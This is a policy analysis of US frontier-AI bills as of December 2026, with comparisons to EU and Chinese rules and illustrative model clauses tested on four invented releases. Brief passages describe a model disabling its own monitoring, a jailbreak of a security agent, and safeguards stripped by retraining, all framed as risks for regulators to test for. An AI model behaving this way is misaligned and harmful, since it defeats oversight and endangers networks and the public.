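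Informal pressure is the hardest thing to challenge in court because there may be no order to contest. In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, SpeechMap objects that Anthropic and the government privately negotiated the safeguards added to Fable 5, so outsiders can't tell which restrictions officials demanded. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lost a case over similar pressure because they couldn't show that officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. FIRE, a free speech group, proposes requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation. The written-request rule for officials would serve the same purpose by giving later plaintiffs the evidence that the users in *Murthy* lacked.

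## Checking a draft: the bills before Congress in December 2026 and the rules abroad

A drafter can check any bill with eight questions. What triggers a review, and who tests the model? What can justify blocking a release, and who has to prove it? How long does the government have to decide, and what happens if it doesn't? What can a court review, and when does an order expire?

By early December 2026, several bills addressed at least some of these questions. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs, and the wording can still change.

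### Where the bills stand

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, seven weeks after releasing a draft of the Great American AI Act. Most of the bill comes from that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives the date of introduction as July 23 and lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

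The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. They released their discussion draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

A question mark in the table means the point is unclear from the sponsors' announcements and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, though the bill itself may settle it.

| | FRONTIER, July text | FRONTIER, November revision | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
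|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for bigger developers | ? | Advanced models; exact line ? | Frontier models; exact line ? |
| Who tests | The developer, plus licensed outside verifiers at the largest companies | Outside verifiers | Outside verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Ground for blocking | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Danger; wording ? | No approval; criteria for approval ? | Unacceptable danger; wording ? |
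| Burden of proof | On the Secretary of Commerce, in a hearing | ? | ? | ? |
| Review clock | None before release | ? | ? | ? |
| Effect of silence | The release goes ahead, and a temporary order lapses | ? | ? | ? |
| Court review | None of a temporary order by itself; deferential for a final one | ? | ? | ? |
| Expiry | Orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable; the Act itself has no end date | ? | ? | ? |

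Too little is known about two other proposals to give each a column. Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would require access to a model 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on September 29, the day Trump reached his accord with the companies. If five developers each submitted a model every six weeks, a 45-day window would put about 5.4 models under review at once on average, compared with 3.6 for a 30-day window. The bill would create a licensing regime if developers still needed approval to release a model after the 45 days, and a notification regime if they didn't.

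Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are also reported to have a draft, but none of its answers to the eight questions is known. It is worth watching because Thune has led the Senate's Republicans since 2025.

### Whom the July text covers

The July FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by launch and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. A developer in this tier must retain an independent verification organization licensed by the government. That organization reports at least every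 six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. It praises the bill for having no revenue floor in the lowest tier, since the earlier draft let a rich lab with no sales train frontier models without any duties. But the higher tiers still require both revenue and spending, so a lab that has spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties.

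A drafter who borrows these tiers should fix the definition of "affiliate". The thresholds count a company together with its affiliates, but the July text defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A large lab could move its frontier project into such a subsidiary, whose own revenue might never reach $50 million. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would cover these subsidiaries.

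Another flaw is that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but never lower them. That makes sense for the dollar amounts, which go out of date as companies grow, but not for compute, since Kaplan's disclosure suggests that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would already be outside the Act. The Canary Institute asked the sponsors to allow the compute threshold to be lowered.

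### The clauses closest to a narrow regime

The July text has no approval step, so a developer can publish its report and launch the model the same day. The government's only power to stop the launch is in Section 8, which works in stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
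2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, without limit, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

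The best feature here is that the provisional order expires by day 45 if the Secretary holds no hearing and makes no finding. The Secretary can't reissue it without materially different facts, and must lift an order early once the developer meets the conditions stated in it. An order can also cover only certain users or ways of getting access, although the Secretary isn't required to choose the mildest order that would work.

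Section 8 also puts the burden of proof on the government, but less firmly than the sponsors suggest in their summary. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary may pick the hearing officer. The right to a hearing applies only to the provisional order, so a developer facing a third renewal can make the government prove its case again only in court, where review is deferential.

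The rule on technical evidence has a smaller gap. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any methods the Department has published for such assessments. If the Department has published none, the Secretary does not have to prepare an assessment. The bill should require the Department to publish methods by a fixed date.

The ground is broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on roughly the scale used in California's SB 53. So only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster may be years away. A model that could help someone make a pathogen poses a present risk even if nobody is planning to make one. The sponsors may want this breadth, and it makes the Secretary's case much easier to prove.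 But a drafter who wants to limit the power to emergencies should apply "imminent" to the harm.

The bill is also unclear about how to compare a model with other AI models. One clause covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available". Another excludes information only if anyone could find it in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If a new model gave the same help as a rival's model already on sale, the new model's developer would say that the help is publicly available, and the government would answer that only non-AI sources count. Under this bill, Anthropic and the Commerce Department would have had this argument over Fable 5 in June.

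The third clause that comes close is exclusivity. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. The clause covers actions that have the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, so officials couldn't avoid it by calling an order something else. It would take effect at the same time as the power it limits.

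But whether the clause applies depends on officials' grounds for acting. Oddly, an official who says a model might kill 51 people has to use Section 8, with its hearing and its 45 days, while one who says it might merely help with ordinary crime, or might reach a foreign army, can still use every existing power. The Commerce Department could have defended its June letter on one of those other grounds. Anthropic could have replied that the real reason was a catastrophic hacking risk, because the clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on that ground, but it would then have had to prove what officials were thinking.

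Other critics want a stronger government. In October Hashim judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and feared that passing it would block stronger rules. An exclusivity clause could have a similar effect if the office that holds the exclusive power can't use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes that office in a single line of the definitions. The Canary Institute adds that the bill gives the office no appropriation and no power to demand documents or investigate. Outside verifiers must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only for the top tier. Below that tier, the Secretary might have to prove a case using whatever the developer chose to report. A drafter who keeps the burden of proof on the government should also give it the power to get evidence.

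### The clauses furthest from one

MONITOR's approval requirement departs furthest from a presumption of approval, because the developer would have to wait for the government's answer whatever the tests had found. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written in September, Schiff called for binding rules, arguing that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and had failed, and that researchers were now losing control of AI agents that worked together. He also praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies. A supporter can add that developers already wait for approval in practice, so a statute would at least make the process public.

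How far MONITOR departs from a narrow regime still depends on details missing from the table. A bill that requires approval but treats 30 days of silence as approval is effectively a notification regime. If developers must instead wait for an answer, a backlog could form like the one for new chemicals at the EPA. Outside verifiers wouldn't prevent it, because someone in the Commerce Department still has to sign the approval.

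For open-weight developers, the criteria for approval matter even more than the deadline. If approval depends on monitoring users or being able to switch the model off, nobody who publishes weights can qualify, and the law would effectively ban open-weight releases even if it never mentions them. Castro's point about foreign open weights would then apply in full. A drafter could avoid most of this problem by requiring approval only for weights that cross the biological threshold.

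The SAFE AI Act goes further by letting the government slow down development itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building its models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider this the bill's most important feature because no earlier bill directly addressed AI systems that improve themselves.

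A limit on growth doesn't belong on a list of grounds for blocking a release, because it would restrict a developer whose models had passed every test, based on what a later model might do. A regime that looks only at releases can't address that later risk. Officials can measure computing power, but a limit on capability faces Lewis's objection that no true scale of AI ability exists. If Congress wants the power to limit growth, it should put it in a separate title with its own burden of proof, so that an argument about pace doesn't delay the release of a finished model.

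In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says that no industry gets to police itself and promises emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy says that companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs's wording suggests that the government would have to identify a danger, while Maloy's suggests that the developer would have to demonstrate safety. The outline promises due process, and anyone judging the bill should check first whether the government or the developer prevails if the tests are inconclusive.

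The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This gives developers who host their models a good reason to monitor what their agents do. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor how others use them, and someone else may have removed the models' safeguards. Unless the text exempts harm caused by other people's changes, this clause could discourage open-weight releases more than any review would.

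Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after an 18-month delay. At the recent pace of releases, developers would launch about 36 frontier models in that time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so an order that lapsed first would never get ordinary review. If the June 12 letter to Anthropic had been a provisional order under Section 8, it could have lasted until July 27. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 12, the Secretary would have had until July 12 to decide. The government actually withdrew its controls on June 30, so no judge could have considered whether the order was lawful. Anthropic would still have been better off in other ways, because the order would have had to describe the risk and state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

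The bill preserves claims that Section 8 itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could claim that a particular order was retaliation for its opinions. The rule is hard to reconcile with the film censorship cases, which allow a brief restraint only if a court rules promptly. Letting a judge hear a challenge to a provisional order within a week would be a small burden on the government when its evidence is good.

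### What Trahan changed, and what states could still do

The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this restriction targeted. ARI objected to the restriction and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Bullock had called the July text's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its much broader override of state law made it harmful on balance.

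Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills. It also lost its Republican co-author, at least formally, though Trahan says talks with Obernolte continue. It is unclear whether the revision keeps the 45-day limit, the burden on the Secretary and the exclusivity clause, so a drafter should compare the two texts on these points before borrowing from either.

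With the override dropped, states could still require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The July text would have barred such requirements, along with other state rules, if they concerned catastrophic risk. Neither MONITOR nor the SAFE AI Act overrides stronger state laws, and an exclusivity clause like Section 8's binds only federal officials. California could therefore block a release even after the developer had cleared a federal review in 30 days.

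Supporters of state laws have good reason to distrust a broad override, because Congress might replace working rules with weaker ones or with none. A narrower clause could leave states free to require reports, audits and incident notices:

> No state may delay or stop the release of a model on a ground listed in this Act while a federal review is under way or after the model has cleared it.

This would protect the federal decision without affecting SB 53. Jacobs, who calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", would probably still object, because the clause would make the Act a ceiling for one kind of decision.

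### The European Union and China

The European Union and China both regulate models before the public gets them, but only China makes developers wait for an answer.

| | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilize people |
| Who tests | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can test later | The developer or a contractor, then officials |
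| Ground for blocking | Systemic risk, or breach of the Act | Mainly unlawful or politically unacceptable content |
| Burden of proof | On the Commission, once the model is on sale | On the developer |
| Review clock | None before release | No firm limit for the security review |
| Effect of silence | The release goes ahead | The service waits |
| Court review | EU courts | General administrative law |
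| Expiry | None stated for a restriction | None stated |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may be due months before release. The developer then has to assess the model's risks, reduce them and protect the weights from theft. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, it sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report by launch, which the Commission does not have to approve. If the developer sends a shorter report by then, the full one may follow up to 15 business days later.

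The Commission's stronger powers apply after a model is released. It can demand documents, test the model and require the developer to reduce a risk if the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Models on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring.

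This design can't produce a backlog of launches, because companies don't have to wait for the AI Office. But it is narrow only before release. The Act applies the "serious and substantiated" test to orders to reduce a risk, but requires only that restricting or recalling a model be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law also requires a restriction or recall to be proportionate, and a company can challenge one in court. Still, an American drafter who wants a narrow regime should copy the entry rules and write a stricter test for action after release.

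The European approach is also weakest for open-weight models. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, in which case their developers must do the same safety work as developers of comparable closed models. But no official has to review a model before release, and a recall can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

China's rules for public generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Older rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days to register a complete file or explain what is missing. This deadline gives developers very little protection because, in practice, the security assessment comes first, usually takes months and has no comparable deadline.

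The Chinese criteria are exact. A technical document of February 2024, the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. A developer can run these tests before filing to estimate whether its model will pass, which no American developer could do under the unpublished White House framework.

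The 5% limit is worth borrowing for a very different purpose. If American officials require a classifier as a condition of release, they could cap the share of harmless requests it may block. Such a cap would have limited the side effects of Anthropic's June classifier.

Chinese regulators had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. The 2024 rate was about 20 a month, ten times CAISI's average rate of model assessments. The comparison favors the Chinese system, because checking answers against a list of forbidden content is much quicker than testing whether a model can break into a network. Still, the Chinese record suggests that licensing can handle many filings when the tests are standard and the developer does most of the work.

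The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public inside mainland China. They don't clearly apply to a lab that only posts weights for download, so a Chinese developer may need clearance for its chatbot at home while anyone abroad can already run the model behind it.

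## A worked example: model clauses and four releases taken through them

The July FRONTIER text comes closest to a narrow regime, but it has no review before release. The short Act below adds one for illustration only. Its clauses, numbers and dates are invented, and a real bill would also need definitions, penalties and funding. "The Secretary" is the Secretary of Commerce.

### Ten illustrative clauses

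> Section 1 (coverage). A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must run the published screening tests on every model it trains with more than 10^25 operations. If the model reaches a published capability line, the developer must file it for review before release. The Secretary may, by written notice, require any other developer to file a model on evidence that it reaches a line. Publishing the weights of a hosted model is a new release. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing is not a release.

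This clause screens widely but reviews only the models that look dangerous. Its last two sentences follow definitions in the July FRONTIER text. A supporter of licensing would instead write "every model above 10^25 operations". An opponent of any review would require only a published safety framework. Ball (2025) drafted a law of that kind in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, preferring ordinary injury lawsuits to licensing. Ball's definition of "affiliate" is worth borrowing whichever side wins, because it covers direct as well as indirect control, which closes the subsidiary gap in FRONTIER.

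> Section 2 (grounds). The Secretary may block a release only if the model, with the safeguards proposed, (a) would let a person without specialist training make a biological weapon, (b) would let a user without expert skill compromise networks that meet the published defensive standard, or (c) in realistic tests, repeatedly attacks outside systems or disables its own monitoring without authorization. Such use or conduct must also be likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No ground applies if a model or tool on the baseline list creates about the same danger.

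The list of grounds is closed, and a tester can check for each one. Anthropic's October draft names similar dangers and the same thresholds but also requires the risk to be "imminent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A court might read that word to exclude a dangerous ability that nobody is yet planning to misuse. Supporters of licensing would instead add "or any other unacceptable risk".

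> Section 3 (burden and standard). The developer must supply the evidence listed in this Act. The Secretary must clear the release unless the evidence shows that a ground is more likely met than not. A hold for one named test requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a ground is met.

An inconclusive review therefore ends in release. Someone who wants developers to prove safety would instead write, "The Secretary may clear a release only if the developer shows that no ground is met."

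> Section 4 (clock). The Secretary has 30 days from a complete filing to decide, plus one day for each federal holiday in that time. The Secretary has three business days to send a single notice listing everything missing from the filing. The Secretary must send the developer any draft finding by day 20, and the developer may answer by day 25. The clock pauses only while a listed item is overdue. If the listed tests are finished and no result comes close to meeting a ground, the Secretary must clear the release within two business days.

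Officials can't stop the clock by asking for more. They would probably prefer "The Secretary may extend the period for good cause."

> Section 5 (silence). If the Secretary has not acted by the last day, the developer may offer hosted access as described in its filing. For weights, the Secretary has 14 more days to decide personally, after which the developer may publish them. Silence never clears weights that reach the biological line, but after 30 more days the developer may ask the court to decide. A clearance by silence is a final decision, and the Secretary must publish the reason for it within five business days.

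The default depends on whether anyone can undo the release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would also let a developer deploy "without penalty" after a missed deadline, but its government evaluators could only recommend changes, not block a model. Khan, who reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, would prefer wording such as "the period extends once, by a fixed time".

> Section 6 (orders). The Secretary may impose conditions for up to six months, limit release to vetted defenders for up to 45 days, or hold release for 14 days for one named test. To withhold the weights or the whole model for up to 12 months, the Secretary must petition the court. After release, the Secretary may restrict a model for seven days on new evidence or, within 30 days of a clearance by silence, on any evidence. The Secretary must state in every order why a milder one would fail and what would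 allow the order to be lifted. The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days.

Officials get several tools and have to start with the mildest that would work. They would prefer the list to end with "or any other appropriate measure". The 14-day answer comes from FRONTIER, where emergency orders also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order says otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Covering modified versions stops a developer from evading an order by renaming the model. This Act leaves out the rule on models trained on outputs because it could also block a harmless small model that learned from the blocked model's answers.

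> Section 7 (exclusivity). No federal officer or agency may delay, restrict or stop the general release of any model because of what it can do, except under this Act. An official who asks a developer to do so voluntarily must ask in writing and send Congress a copy. This section does not affect measures aimed at a particular recipient.

This rules out another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* presents that letter as a step toward something "far worse" than a drug-style regulator. Defenders of the president's existing powers would use a standard saving clause, such as the one in Ball's draft: "Nothing in this Act limits any otherwise applicable Federal law."

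> Section 8 (court). The Secretary must file any petition before the clock, hold or emergency order runs out. The release or restriction then stays as it is for up to 21 days, and the court may add 14 more days if the Secretary is likely to succeed. After that, the developer may release the model unless the court has found, without deference to the Secretary, that a ground is more likely than not met.

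The government has to persuade a judge, and delay in court favors the developer. Officials would rather have the "arbitrary, capricious" standard in FRONTIER.

Anthropic's draft also leaves the decision to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking, Hashim reported. Section 8 doesn't require weighing either harm, because Congress would have weighed both when it wrote the grounds for a block. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said that the draft doesn't contain everything the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was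 Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that offering it as a template was still a very bad sign.

> Section 9 (reporting). Within ten days of each decision, the Secretary must publish the outcome, any ground at issue, the tests run and the staff hours spent. Each January the Secretary must publish figures for the year, and the Government Accountability Office must check them against a sample of files.

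Outsiders can then follow each review without seeing the test questions. FRONTIER requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders. Congress would know about a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days, but the public might never hear of it. A security agency would add an exception allowing the Secretary to withhold publication when he or she considers it unwise.

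> Section 10 (expiry). This Act expires five years after the first filing, but section 7 and the Secretary's power to restrict a released model remain in force for one more year. The Government Accountability Office must report on the Act's record one year before the Act expires.

A sunset clause makes Congress look at the record before it renews the regime. Exclusivity lasts a year longer than the rest, because otherwise the Commerce Department could send is-informed letters again the day after the regime expired. During that extra year, though, nobody could block a dangerous model before release. A sunset can also apply to only part of a law. In Ball's draft, only the bar on new state rules ends after three years, while developers' duties to publish continue.

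Five years is long enough to collect some evidence. If officials block two or three models a year, three years would give Congress fewer than ten cases to judge. Someone opposed to any review might write "two years after enactment", which could end the Act soon after the office had hired its staff, while supporters of licensing would delete the section.

### The timetable

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
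| 0 | The developer files the listed evidence and provides working access to the model |
| 3 | Last day for the notice of missing items, if the developer filed on a Monday or Tuesday |
| 20 | Last day for officials to send notice of a specific concern |
| 25 | Last day for the developer's reply |
| 30 | Clearance, conditions, staged release, a 14-day test hold, or a petition to the court |
| 44 | A test hold ends |
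| 51 | A petition filed on day 30 lapses unless the court has agreed with it or added time |

The longest wait without pauses or holidays is 79 days, for a model that goes through a test hold, a petition and an extended court period. This limit doesn't apply to biological weights that clear only by an actual decision.

### Four invented releases

The following models are as fictional as the Act. Their developers all file in the same spring.

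Fir is a hosted update of a general model. Its developer submits a complete file on March 6. With safeguards off, Fir breaks into the test network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same rate as a rival model on the baseline list. Its biology and control results fall far short of the grounds. Testing ends on March 14, and the Secretary clears the model on March 16, day 10.

Ten attempts are a small sample. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in six or fewer attempts in about 12% of such tests, so the office could miss a real improvement. An outside observer would see the clearance, the number of attempts and the roughly 500 staff hours spent, and could ask for more attempts next time.

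Ginkgo is a hosted agent for security work. Its developer files it for review on March 13. With safeguards off, it succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the best model on the baseline list. With safeguards on, it refuses until a tester finds a partial jailbreak after 60 hours. On April 2, officials send notice of a specific concern that the jailbreak may restore the full ability. The developer replies on April 7 that its system could detect repeated attempts and close the account, and offers to turn that feature on.

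By April 12 officials have reasonable grounds for concern but not enough proof, so they order a 14-day hold for one test, in which people of ordinary skill try to use the jailbreak to take over the network. The testers succeed in 11 of 20 attempts against the version originally filed and in none of 20 with account monitoring on. On April 22 the Secretary finds that the filed version meets the cyber ground and clears Ginkgo on condition that monitoring stays on until October 22.

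Zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so the developer also has to report how many accounts it closes. An order for "further cyber evaluation" would have made the hold much less useful, because nobody could have said when the evaluation was finished. An observer would see the named test, its result and a condition that matches the ground for the hold.

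Hazel is another hosted model, filed on March 27. The office moves its hacking testers to Ginkgo's hold for ten days, and by April 26, day 30, it has finished only four of the six listed tests on Hazel. The developer opens hosted access the next day. On May 3 the Secretary publishes a statement that lists the unfinished tests and attributes the delay to the shortage of testers. The office finishes them on May 9 and finds nothing close to a ground.

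If a late test had found a serious hacking risk, the Secretary could have restricted Hazel for seven days and petitioned the court, but customers would already have had the model for 12 days. If one of the unfinished tests had been about pathogens, that access could have been disastrous, so a cautious drafter would extend the rule for biological weights to hosted access.

Hazel would appear on the public list of models cleared without a decision. One such case in a quarter with 11 reviews is 9%, just under the 10% level at which the Secretary might have to ask Congress for help, and a second case would exceed that level.

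Juniper's developer wants to host the model and publish its weights. It files on April 10 with the results of a trial in which novices attempted a harmless simulation of key steps in making a pathogen. With the best tools on the baseline list, 3 of 20 novices succeeded. With Juniper and its safeguards, 4 of 20 did. Government testers then remove the safeguards in two days by retraining the model, and 12 of 20 new novices succeed with that version. If that version were no more helpful than the baseline tools, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

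The notice on April 30 therefore concerns only the weights. The developer answers on May 5 that a simulation isn't a real laboratory. On May 10 the Secretary clears hosted access and petitions the court to block the release of the weights. The judge hears the testers, agrees with the Secretary on May 26 and issues an order that expires a year later.

The worst failure here would be for the judge neither to rule nor to extend the time by May 31, because the developer could then publish the weights and nobody could recall them. The order could also become pointless if someone abroad publishes an equally capable model in September. The developer could then ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days.

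If the developer lets customers fine-tune Juniper on its servers, they might also remove the safeguards without having the weights. In FRONTIER, a new fine-tuning feature can count as a substantial modification, and Section 1 should likewise treat it as a new release. An observer would see the court docket and an unclassified summary of the scores, but not the laboratory protocol. They could therefore check that officials compared Juniper with existing tools, but could not repeat the trial.

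### Figures to publish every year

Individual cases like these can look reasonable even if officials are gradually blocking more releases than the Act was meant to block, or have stopped reviewing any of them closely. The yearly figures should let outsiders notice either problem.

| Figure | What could signal creep | What could signal rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions, including those required by written notice | They grow faster than frontier releases | They fall while frontier releases grow |
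| Median days to a decision, and the wait for the slowest tenth | Either rises without harder cases | Both fall along with staff hours per model |
| Pauses and test holds | They become routine | Officials accept incomplete files without pausing |
| Holds and conditions, by ground | One ground covers ever milder risks | None for years, although test scores keep rising |
| Holds that a court or the Secretary reversed | A large share | None, because officials act only in the most obvious cases |
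| Clearances by silence | Few, while refusals cluster in the last three days | More than one in ten reviews |
| Serious harms from cleared models | Holds increase although harms stay rare | Harms come from abilities that the tests covered |

The median review time alone can hide a serious backlog. If 30 of 43 models clear on day 10 and the other 13 wait 79 days, the median is still 10 days. The office should also publish the average time between a developer's first contact and its filing. If reviews get ten days shorter while talks before filing get 40 days longer, officials have moved the delay to the period before the review clock starts.

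The number of holds in a single year is too small to judge by. If the true average is two a year, chance alone would produce five or more in about one year out of twenty. A rise over three years would mean more, especially if the written reasons describe smaller harms each time. Reversals are also hard to interpret, since officials who never lose in court may be careful or may be avoiding every difficult case.

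The number of harms from cleared models is the most important figure and probably the least reliable. Attackers often combine several models, and victims may not know which ones were used. The office should count a case only if investigators find that a cleared model contributed materially, and report separately how many cases they couldn't resolve. It should also publish the total number of days that models spent awaiting clearance, because nobody can count the patches that defenders would have written with an earlier release.

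The clearest sign of creep would be an increase in holds and conditions, imposed for milder risks and reversed more often. The signs of rubber-stamping would be shorter reviews, fewer staff hours and no holds, followed by harms that the listed tests should have predicted. A run of safe models would also produce few holds, so the Government Accountability Office could occasionally submit a disguised model that outside experts already know meets a ground for a hold, then publish whether the reviewers caught it.
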